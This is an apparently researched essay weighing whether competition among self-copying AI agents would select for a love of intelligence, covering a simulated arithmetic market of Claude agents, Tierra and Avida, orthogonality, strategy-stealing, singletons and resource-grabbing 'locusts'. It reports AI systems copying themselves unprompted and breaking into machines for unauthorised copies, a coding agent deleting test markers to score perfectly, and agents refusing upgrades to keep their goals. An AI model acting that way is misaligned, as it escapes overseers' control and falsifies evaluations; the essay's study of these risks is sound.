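The two sides also classify the Darwin Gödel Machine differently. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry see it as a step towards ecosystem selection because its agents improve their own ability to write code. Boudry objects that people chose the coding tests that determine which agents become parents. Boudry is right that people set the criteria, but here they are breeding programs that improve themselves.

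PNAS published a shorter version of Boudry's case as a letter, *Domesticated, not feral*. It agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous but said the paper overstated how close we are to it. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argued that with so much at stake, governments should prepare for the worst outcome that experts consider possible. They added that breeders can judge a complex AI system only by how it behaves, so their tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures.

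The arithmetic of testing supports them on that last point. A system that passes 1,000 independent tests could still have a failure rate of up to about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. With a million uses a day, that could mean up to about 3,000 daily failures. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responds that dog breeders also had only behaviour and appearance to go by. But a breeder who misjudged a dog could usually try again, whereas Müller and colleagues worry about irreversible mistakes.

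Müller and colleagues address how near the danger is by citing experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which they broke into machines to make unauthorised copies. They acknowledge that these abilities did not come from evolution. Copying alone would not start evolution, since all of Lewontin's conditions must hold for many generations. *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, from The Brighter Side of News, reports two caveats in the original paper: known agents could not yet fully replicate themselves, and open-ended self-improvement remained largely confined to test environments.

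Boudry expects some AI systems to go feral eventually and supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. He thinks the likely result is an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which neither side has won in decades. A rogue system could win for good only if it improved itself too fast for anyone to respond. Boudry finds this very implausible, since parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and predators rarely kill all their prey.

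Yet a footnote to the same essay mentions one exception, the extinction of several species of large mammals by early humans. This is a strong precedent for Land's view, because the most intelligent species won. Boudry answers that those mammals were no match for people, whereas a feral AI system would have to compete with domesticated ones. The strength of this answer depends on how far a rogue system could get ahead of the others, which in turn depends on the returns to improvement and how quickly its rivals could copy it.

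In a letter that PNAS published eight days after the reply, *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) propose that regulators ask whether any given AI system can "become a lineage". Assessors would check whether it can create new instances of itself, pass on prompts, memories or code, vary what it passes on, face some form of selection, and act on the world through tools such as web browsers and cloud accounts. Developers would also have to keep records of descent. These records could show whether, as Land's argument requires, systems that devote more resources to improvement leave more successors, and whether those successors devote as much.

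### A market for arithmetic

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) tested how competition affects AI agents when no person picks the winners. Each market contained 20 agents, all running the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to solve the same problem, which involved multiplying two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtracting one product from the other.

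Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for every answer, right or wrong. One type of market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer and didn't charge for tokens. The other charged one unit for each token an agent wrote and had no fines. Agents whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt. To replace each one, the experimenters picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had the language model rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation".

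Nobody told the agents how the market paid, or that they could go bankrupt. They had no memory of earlier rounds and received no feedback, so they couldn't plan or learn. The model that rewrote the prompts wasn't given the rules either. Any adaptation to the market had to come from removing some prompts and copying others.

To see how prompts would change through rewriting alone, Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a neutral condition without payments. Each round, they removed two agents at random and replaced them with altered copies of randomly chosen agents. They ran each condition ten times.

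| Condition | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The payment rules explain the directions of change. With fines, an agent needed to be right at least 80% of the time to break even, and the average agent lost about 215 units in the first round. With a charge per token, an agent needed to use no more than 100 tokens to break even, and the average agent lost about 209 units in the first round. In the last round, agents in the token markets still lost about 60 units on average, so selection for shorter answers had probably not finished.

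Accuracy collapsed in the token markets because agents that wrote out their working were more often right but also used more tokens. The markets did not penalise correct answers themselves. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82. Similarly, in Lande and Arnold's shield bugs, selection against large wings also held back the size of the thorax.

The surviving prompts in the markets with fines instructed agents to work step by step and check their calculations. In the token markets, one surviving prompt included "You are a silent calculator" and another included "Do not write a single word". In eight of the ten token runs, all the agents in the last round descended from a single founder, which never happened in the neutral runs.

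Accuracy also rose in the neutral condition, from 38% to 67%, without any selection. With only ten runs this rise was not statistically significant, but it suggests that the language model tended to write prompts that encouraged more careful work. The same tendency may explain some of the rise from 37% to 94%. Final accuracy was still significantly higher with fines than in the neutral condition, but token use was not significantly higher, so Pilgrim and colleagues couldn't attribute the longer answers to selection.

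The evidence for selection against accuracy is stronger, because accuracy fell in the token markets even though rewriting alone seemed to raise it. Competition can therefore make a population less capable if capability uses resources and earns nothing. Intelligence was a handicap in these markets because it required tokens, whereas lumpenspace treats it as useful almost everywhere.

Few customers would pay for arithmetic that is wrong nine times out of ten. If they also fined errors, the result could change. Take agents that are right 94% of the time and use 443 tokens, and others that are right 10% of the time and use 160. At one unit per token, the accurate agents spend 283 units more per problem but make 0.84 fewer errors. They do better if the fine for an error is more than

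283/0.84 ≈ 337 units.

If the fine is lower than that, the silent calculators win. In practice, buyers often can't or don't check answers, and the errors they miss incur no fine. If they notice only half of all errors, the fine has to be about 674 units to have the same effect.

The experiment used one model, with extended reasoning switched off, on one kind of problem. The agents couldn't trade or communicate. They also couldn't spend money on improvement, so the experiment tested selection on accuracy, not on the improvement share. Pilgrim and colleagues had also adjusted some settings in a pilot. They did not test a market that priced both accuracy and tokens, which would be closer to the markets AI companies face.

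### Programs that copied themselves

People wrote the payment rules in those markets and controlled the copying. Tierra, a virtual computer that the ecologist Tom Ray built in 1990 and described in print the following year, offers a closer look at ecosystem selection. *The artificial life lesson*, by adaptivesoftware, describes its main features. Ray wrote a single 80-instruction program that only copied itself into free memory. A scheduler gave each program turns on the processor, and a "reaper" deleted programs when memory filled up. Random changes to the code produced variation.

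Ray did not define a goal or score the programs. They got shorter because, when all programs receive equal turns, one with fewer instructions to copy can reproduce more often. Parasites soon evolved that had lost the instructions for copying and used a neighbour's instead. One common parasite had only 45 instructions. Hosts then evolved resistance, and hyperparasites evolved to exploit the parasites. Eventually, some programs could reproduce without help using 22 instructions.

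The descendants of Ray's program had become better at reproducing, but mostly by doing less. A program that carried extra code to prepare for some future challenge would have copied itself more slowly and been outnumbered by shorter ones long before the challenge came. Still, the outcome depended partly on how Ray allotted processor time. He could give longer programs proportionally longer turns, which removed the advantage of being short.

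Complexity can increase when the environment rewards it. In 2003 Richard Lenski, Charles Ofria, Robert Pennock and Christoph Adami reported an experiment in Avida, a later system in which self-copying programs could gain extra processor time by performing logical operations on numbers. They rewarded nine operations, the harder ones more heavily. The hardest, called EQU, compares two numbers digit by digit and takes at least 19 instructions in Avida. The ancestral program could copy itself but could not perform any of the nine operations.

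EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations. Programs evolved it by combining and altering code that already performed simpler operations, and some of the mutations that led to it were harmful when they first appeared. In another 50 populations, Lenski and colleagues rewarded only EQU, and it never evolved. Evolving EQU required useful intermediate steps, as did evolving the mutation-prone switch in Barnett's bacteria.

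Avida falls between breeder and ecosystem selection, because the programs copied themselves but people chose which operations to reward with processor time. Enemies can also create selection pressure for complexity. The Brighter Side of News describes experiments in Avida in which hosts and parasites evolved together and repeatedly produced more complex functions.

Escaped AI agents would have more ways to obtain resources than the programs in Tierra did. An agent that could earn money or break into computers might use its intelligence to obtain far more processing power than it needed to run, which would make up for its extra code. But it would also compete with smaller agents that could run on cheaper machines or use resources that the more intelligent agents had obtained. Open selection could favour greater intelligence in some places and simpler programs in others.

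Selection could favour different behaviours within one lineage. In Lo and Zhao's model, if improving succeeded in 70% of generations and copying succeeded only in the other 30%, the fastest-growing lineage would be the one in which 70% of members improve and 30% copy.

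## Whether an agent must value improvement for its own sake

In the arithmetic markets, agents went bankrupt because of what they wrote, regardless of why they wrote it. The same is true of selection in general. An agent that loves intelligence and one that loves chess leave the same number of copies if they spend the same share of their resources on improvement at the same times. Competition favours the agent that loves intelligence only if its motive makes it act differently and that difference raises its fitness.

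### Any goal, similar means

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) states the two theses on which most of this debate depends. One is the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which an agent can use to count grains of sand as well as to cure diseases. There are minor exceptions. For instance, a very simple system couldn't hold a very complicated goal, and an intelligent system with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

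The other thesis, instrumental convergence, is close to Omohundro's argument that most final goals lead to the same instrumental ones, but Bostrom pays more attention to when an agent should not pursue them. Knowledge and intelligence take time, effort and storage, and an agent with reliable expert advice may need little of either itself. The larva of the sea squirt swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its brain. At the other extreme, an agent with a chance of becoming the first superintelligence, and so shaping the future, would have reason to value improving its mind very highly.

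*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* makes the same complaint as lumpenspace, that people slide from what could exist to what we should expect in practice. The complaint is reasonable, but instrumental convergence is a problem for Land's view even if intelligence and goals tend to be related. If agents with very different goals behave similarly, selection can do little to favor one goal over another.

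### Copying a rival's strategy

*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) states a similar idea in terms of competition. The assumption is that for any strategy an AI system with goals people don't share could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources has a matching strategy that would gain them about as much. The influence has to be flexible, like money or computing power, so that its owner can decide later how to use it.

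The name "strategy-stealing" comes from a proof about games such as noughts and crosses. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy, so both players would win, which is impossible. The proof works only because an extra move is never a disadvantage in these games.

Applied to self-improvement, the assumption means that a chess lover can copy whatever a lover of intelligence does, for as long as it works, and play chess afterwards. Christiano listed several exceptions. Developers may find it easier to build AI systems for some goals than for others. People have to stay alive and stay in touch with the world without losing their sanity, and they want many things besides influence. Most of these exceptions are human limitations. A chess-loving program doesn't need food, for example, so these limitations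 give us little reason to expect it to lose to a program that loves intelligence.

In a comment on the post, Wei Dai objected that people can't copy a strategy they don't understand. That is a serious problem for people facing a far more intelligent rival, but it doesn't arise when competitors are equally capable and differ only in what they want.

Dai and Christiano also disagreed about impatience. Christiano had argued that agents who care less than others about the distant future lose some influence over it, but only once. Dai replied that even a single loss could forfeit much of the future's potential value. The effect of selection depends heavily on whether the loss is repeated. A lineage that spends half its resources on chess at the start, and then competes as hard as anyone, stays half as large as it could have been. If it spends a little on chess in every period, it falls further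 behind each time.

### The burden of a fixed goal

According to *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a fixed goal is a repeated burden. A paperclip maximiser would have to learn enough science and strategy to defeat everyone else. It would have to preserve the meaning of "paperclip" whenever its picture of the world changed, and keep paperclips as its final goal even after discovering that it had acquired this goal by accident in training. It would also have to refuse changes to itself that would make its motives more adaptive, while defending itself against rivals that pursued general capability directly.

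lumpenspace most stresses the work of translating a goal into the agent's current understanding of the world. "Paperclip" is an everyday human concept, so an agent that has come to understand the world in terms of some deeper physics has to keep computing which arrangements of matter count as bent wire. A goal such as becoming more intelligent is supposed to need much less of this work, because it refers to something the agent uses in every task. lumpenspace also expects such a goal to hold up better when the agent reflects on it or meets surprises.

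Some of these burdens fall on every competitor, since an agent that values intelligence for its own sake must also learn physics and defend itself. An agent can also keep a goal after learning that it arose by accident, just as people love their children even though they know that evolution gave them that love. One commenter on the essay predicted that critics would reply this way.

An agent can mostly postpone the translation while it is still gathering resources. It doesn't need to settle what counts as a paperclip yet, as long as it will be able to do so later. Intelligence may need just as much translating, because an agent that has rebuilt its own mind several times has to decide what "more intelligent" now means. If it wants more intelligence at every step, it can't postpone that decision. The coding agent that earned a perfect score by deleting the markers its test relied on shows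 how easily such a measure can go wrong.

The case of an agent that refuses upgrades is harder to dismiss. Land imagines offering Gandhi a pill that would greatly increase his intelligence but might change what he wants, in ways he couldn't predict without taking it. Refusing means trusting something more than intelligence, and Land thinks nobody can keep that up for long. Dai answered that Gandhi could, for example, look for a way to become more intelligent that is less likely to change his values. That is sensible, but the search takes time, and less careful rivals will be improving in the meantime.

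### How much the burden matters

Let c be the fraction by which a fixed goal reduces a lineage's growth rate. If the lineage starts level with an unburdened rival, then after the rival has doubled D times it is ahead by a factor of

2^(cD).

A hundred doublings are about enough to grow from one kilogram of computers to the mass of the Sun.

| Reduction in growth rate (c) | Rival's lead after 100 doublings | Doublings until the rival is ten times as large |
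|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,024-fold | 33 |
| 1% | 2-fold | 332 |
| 0.1% | 7% | about 3,300 |
| One in a million | 0.007% | about 3.3 million |

An agent would be in the first row, and would lose badly, if it turned down one upgrade in ten because it couldn't confirm that its goal would survive, and if all its growth came from upgrades of equal value. The computation needed to keep track of paperclips probably belongs in a lower row, since the agent has to redo the translation only when its world-model changes. In the lower rows, an early start or a lucky discovery would matter far more than this extra computation. A small constant burden decides the outcome only if the competition is very long and the rivals are otherwise closely matched.

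Nobody has measured c, so lumpenspace could be right that it is large. But an agent that wants to keep its love of intelligence also has to turn down upgrades that might remove it. Upgrades may threaten a love of intelligence less often than a love of paperclips, which would give an agent that loves intelligence some advantage over one that loves paperclips, though lumpenspace doesn't show how much. Neither would beat an equally capable agent that accepted every useful upgrade because it didn't mind its goals changing.

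### Goals that change with understanding

lumpenspace uses human beings as evidence of where such goals would drift. Our ancestors' urge to explore the next valley has grown into a wish to map the radiation left over from the Big Bang, and the pursuit of status has led to rockets and abstract mathematics. Goals evidently do generalise in this way. But lumpenspace's list of things people have come to care about also includes monasteries, animal welfare, dead strangers and fictional characters, which looks more like goals spreading out than converging on intelligence.

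Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has proposed an "obliqueness thesis" that fits this pattern. Taylor thinks that greater intelligence changes an agent's goals without determining what they become. The thesis rejects the strong form of orthogonality, which holds that a goal makes an agent harder to build only to the extent that the goal is hard to pursue. It also rejects "diagonality", Taylor's term for the view, derived from Land, that final goals converge on a single point as intelligence rises.

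Part of the argument is that agents don't divide neatly into beliefs that learning changes and goals that it leaves alone. Suppose an agent thinks a storm 25% likely and gives full weight to whatever would happen in one. It will make exactly the same choices as an agent that thinks a storm 40% likely and gives those outcomes half the weight. For outcomes worth U in a storm and V otherwise, the second agent's expected value is

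0.4 × U/2 + 0.6 × V = 0.8 × (0.25U + 0.75V),

which is always four-fifths of the first agent's, so both rank every option in the same order. Their behaviour can't tell us which part is belief and which is goal. Selection can't separate the two either.

Taylor's other main example is logical induction, an idealised way of reasoning in which many programs bet on mathematical statements and the prices serve as probabilities. For statements that can never be proved or disproved, the final probabilities can depend on how the procedure was set up, so different reasoners can reach different answers. But the probabilities also change as the procedure works through related statements. Taylor expects much of what we call an agent's values to behave in both these ways.

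The example is an analogy and doesn't show how far a real system's goals would move. Readers of lumpenspace's essay disagreed about the human evidence. One noted that physics students learn quantum mechanics, which overturns much of what they believed about matter, without changing their taste in art. Another replied that gaining or losing a belief in God can change a person's goals a great deal. lumpenspace has in mind much larger increases in intelligence than a physics course provides, and nobody has observed those.

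lumpenspace cites Taylor's thesis in support and then goes further, claiming that the drift has a direction. Taylor has some sympathy with this. Asked to picture orthogonality and diagonality as two axes, Taylor's rough guess is that the truth is only about three degrees from Land's, though Taylor also admits that it isn't clear what question the number answers. Even so, the thesis itself supplies only half of what Land needs. It makes an eternal paperclip maximiser less likely, but it leaves open whether the goals that replace paperclips have anything to do with intelligence.

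### Knowing when to stop

Valuing improvement for its own sake can also be a handicap. An agent that values nothing else has no reason to stop researching when another hour of it adds less to its fitness than an hour of copying itself, defence or trade would. It will lose to an agent that switches, just as a plant that grows leaves until the frost loses to one that switches to making seeds in time.

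A simple-minded improver would neglect copies, defences and trading partners, but an intelligent one would postpone some research to get them, because they would let it do more research later. Omohundro's argument applies to an agent that values intelligence just as it does to one that values chess. For most of a long competition, a patient improver and a patient chess player could follow the same schedule.

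An agent that values chess and one that values self-improvement behave differently when they know that a contest is about to end and further investment would have no later use. The chess player plays chess and the improver does research. Neither makes copies just to have more of them, so both then leave fewer than an agent that wants copies for their own sake. If selection acts on final goals, it most directly favours the goal of spreading. In *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, Millidge describes the fear that AI systems could multiply until resources were scarce, and that competition would then turn them all into maximisers of power, resources and reproduction. Such systems would become more intelligent only as far as this helped them to reproduce.

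It also matters whose intelligence the agent values. Suppose a rival can get twice as much improvement from an hour of computing. An agent that wants there to be as much intelligence as possible should give the rival its computers, and its own lineage will die out. An agent that cares only about its own intelligence and that of its descendants will keep them. But it survives the competition because it is attached to its own lineage, and a chess-playing agent could have the same attachment.

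Valuing improvement would most help agents that plan badly. A young animal can't work out what it will learn by exploring, but curiosity gets it to explore anyway. An AI system that underrated research, perhaps because it couldn't anticipate surprising results, might likewise do better if it enjoyed research for its own sake. In the earlier growth model with β = 1, long-run growth depends on x(1 − x), where x is the share of resources a lineage spends on improvement, and is highest when x is 50%. If a system underestimates the returns and would spend only 30%, curiosity that adds 20 percentage points raises x(1 − x) from 0.21 to 0.25. If the system had estimated the returns correctly, it would already spend 50%, and the same curiosity would push its share to 70% and lower x(1 − x) to 0.21.

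This is probably the best case for lumpenspace's claim about surprises. But on this argument, a love of improvement corrects for poor foresight, and an agent that had learned from experience how often surprises occur could set aside resources for them without loving improvement. The correction should therefore become less useful as agents get better at planning, which is the opposite of what Land predicts.

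### Winning early

These arguments assume that competition continues. One system or coalition might instead gain control early and become what Bostrom calls a singleton, an agent with no significant rivals that can decide global policy alone. If it then fixed its goals permanently, it would keep the ones it had when it took over, even if others would have won a longer contest.

Lumpenspace replies that a ruler needs intelligence to stay in power, and also finds it odd that an agent could be reflective enough to defeat everyone yet never question a goal left over from training. But a ruler can keep using intelligence without valuing it for its own sake. In Bostrom's example, an agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips might make them and then keep acquiring computers to check its count, because it would have no better use for the computers.

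A singleton may also have reasons not to improve. Bostrom mentions technologies that it would never use, that would take more resources to develop than they were worth, or that might threaten its stability. A more capable successor could be the greatest threat to that stability.

In the comments, lumpenspace compared a singleton to the Roman, Aztec and British empires, each of which dominated its own smaller world. lumpenspace argued that a ruling power must keep advancing, or it will decay and selection will resume among its parts. The British Empire, for example, helped produce the Industrial Revolution and later stagnated and broke up.

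Those empires are real precedents, but their rulers were mortal and couldn't pass their goals on exactly. Software can compare several copies of a file and correct any differences. If each of three copies has a one-in-a-million chance of an error in a given binary digit, and the errors are independent, a majority will be wrong only about three times in a trillion. This protects the text of a goal very well but its meaning less well, because a ruler that keeps learning may come to interpret the same text differently, as Taylor's argument suggests. A singleton that stopped learning could probably keep its goal for a very long time, but it might miss a new threat. lumpenspace concedes that the position would be much less comforting if a singleton locked in a narrow goal before selection had time to act.

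### The limits of technology

Competition could also continue after technology has reached its physical limits. One critic of lumpenspace's essay argued that selection would then favour simpler minds. Thinking uses energy, and intelligence can make up for this by finding new sources while any remain. Once the supply is fixed, any intelligence a lineage doesn't need wastes energy. The critic suggested that the last survivors might be probes just intelligent enough to copy themselves across space.

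Another commenter replied that the species that thinks most has taken control of most of Earth's resources, so the burden of proof lies with the critic. This success is good evidence about a period when much remained to be discovered, but weak evidence about what happens afterwards. Even at the limits of technology, however, rivals could surprise each other with new strategies, so a lineage would probably need more than the bare minimum of intelligence.

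lumpenspace's own answer was that intelligence shouldn't be confused with constant thinking. What an agent needs, on this account, is the capacity to think hard when that will help, without the habit of doing it when it won't. This is a good answer to the critic, but it gives up most of the claim about motive. An agent that thinks only when thinking helps with something else is using intelligence as a means.

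### Whether other goals can wait

If selection most directly favours the goal of spreading, agents with any other goal may be at a disadvantage, whether they value intelligence, chess or human happiness. Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, calls agents that only want to grow and consume resources as fast as possible "locusts". A paperclip maximiser and a utilitarian would both prefer not to waste galaxies in a race, so they could agree to slow down. Locusts would refuse, because they would rather burn a galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner.

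Carlsmith regards locusts as the most worrying way for strategy-stealing to fail, and thinks that coming to value useful things for their own sake may be a competitive advantage. This is close to Land's view, except that the useful things here are power and growth. Locusts would probably have to be very intelligent to build spaceships and defeat intelligent rivals. Carlsmith grants that a simpler kind of locust might win in some conditions, and doubts that competitors can be ranked on a single scale, since a shark would beat a gorilla in water but lose on land.

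Carl Shulman had earlier compared locusts with a civilisation that wants to fill the universe with happy lives, and concluded that the civilisation would be almost exactly as competitive. It could expand at nearly full speed until no unclaimed galaxies were left within reach, and only then start creating happy lives. Its probes would need instructions for that last step, but they would already carry enormous amounts of data for navigation and construction. Shulman guessed that the extra instructions might slow them by only one part in a trillion. After 10 billion light-years, they would be a hundredth of a light-year behind, a delay of about four days at close to the speed of light.

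Such a small penalty could still decide the outcome if reachable space were unlimited. Suppose the two civilisations start ten light-years apart. With a penalty of one part in a trillion, the locusts must travel about 10 trillion light-years to gain ten light-years on the others. Because the universe is expanding, only galaxies within a few billion light-years are reachable, so they would run out of reachable space long before that. With a penalty of 1%, the locusts would gain the same distance after only 1,000 light-years and could then surround their rivals.

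The result therefore depends on how much speed the patient civilisation gives up. Shulman expects it to burn resources for speed too, as long as this gains more resources than it uses, and to stop as the last galaxies fill up. Defence may be a bigger problem, because if attacking a settled galaxy is easier than defending one, the patient civilisation can never safely turn its resources to happy lives. Carlsmith is unsure whether defence will be easier. He thinks the best futures would probably require some way of preventing locusts from arising or growing powerful, but he fears what people might do with that much control.

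The economist Robin Hanson agreed with Shulman that patient colonisers could end up with a large share of the universe, but noted that this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human who has it.
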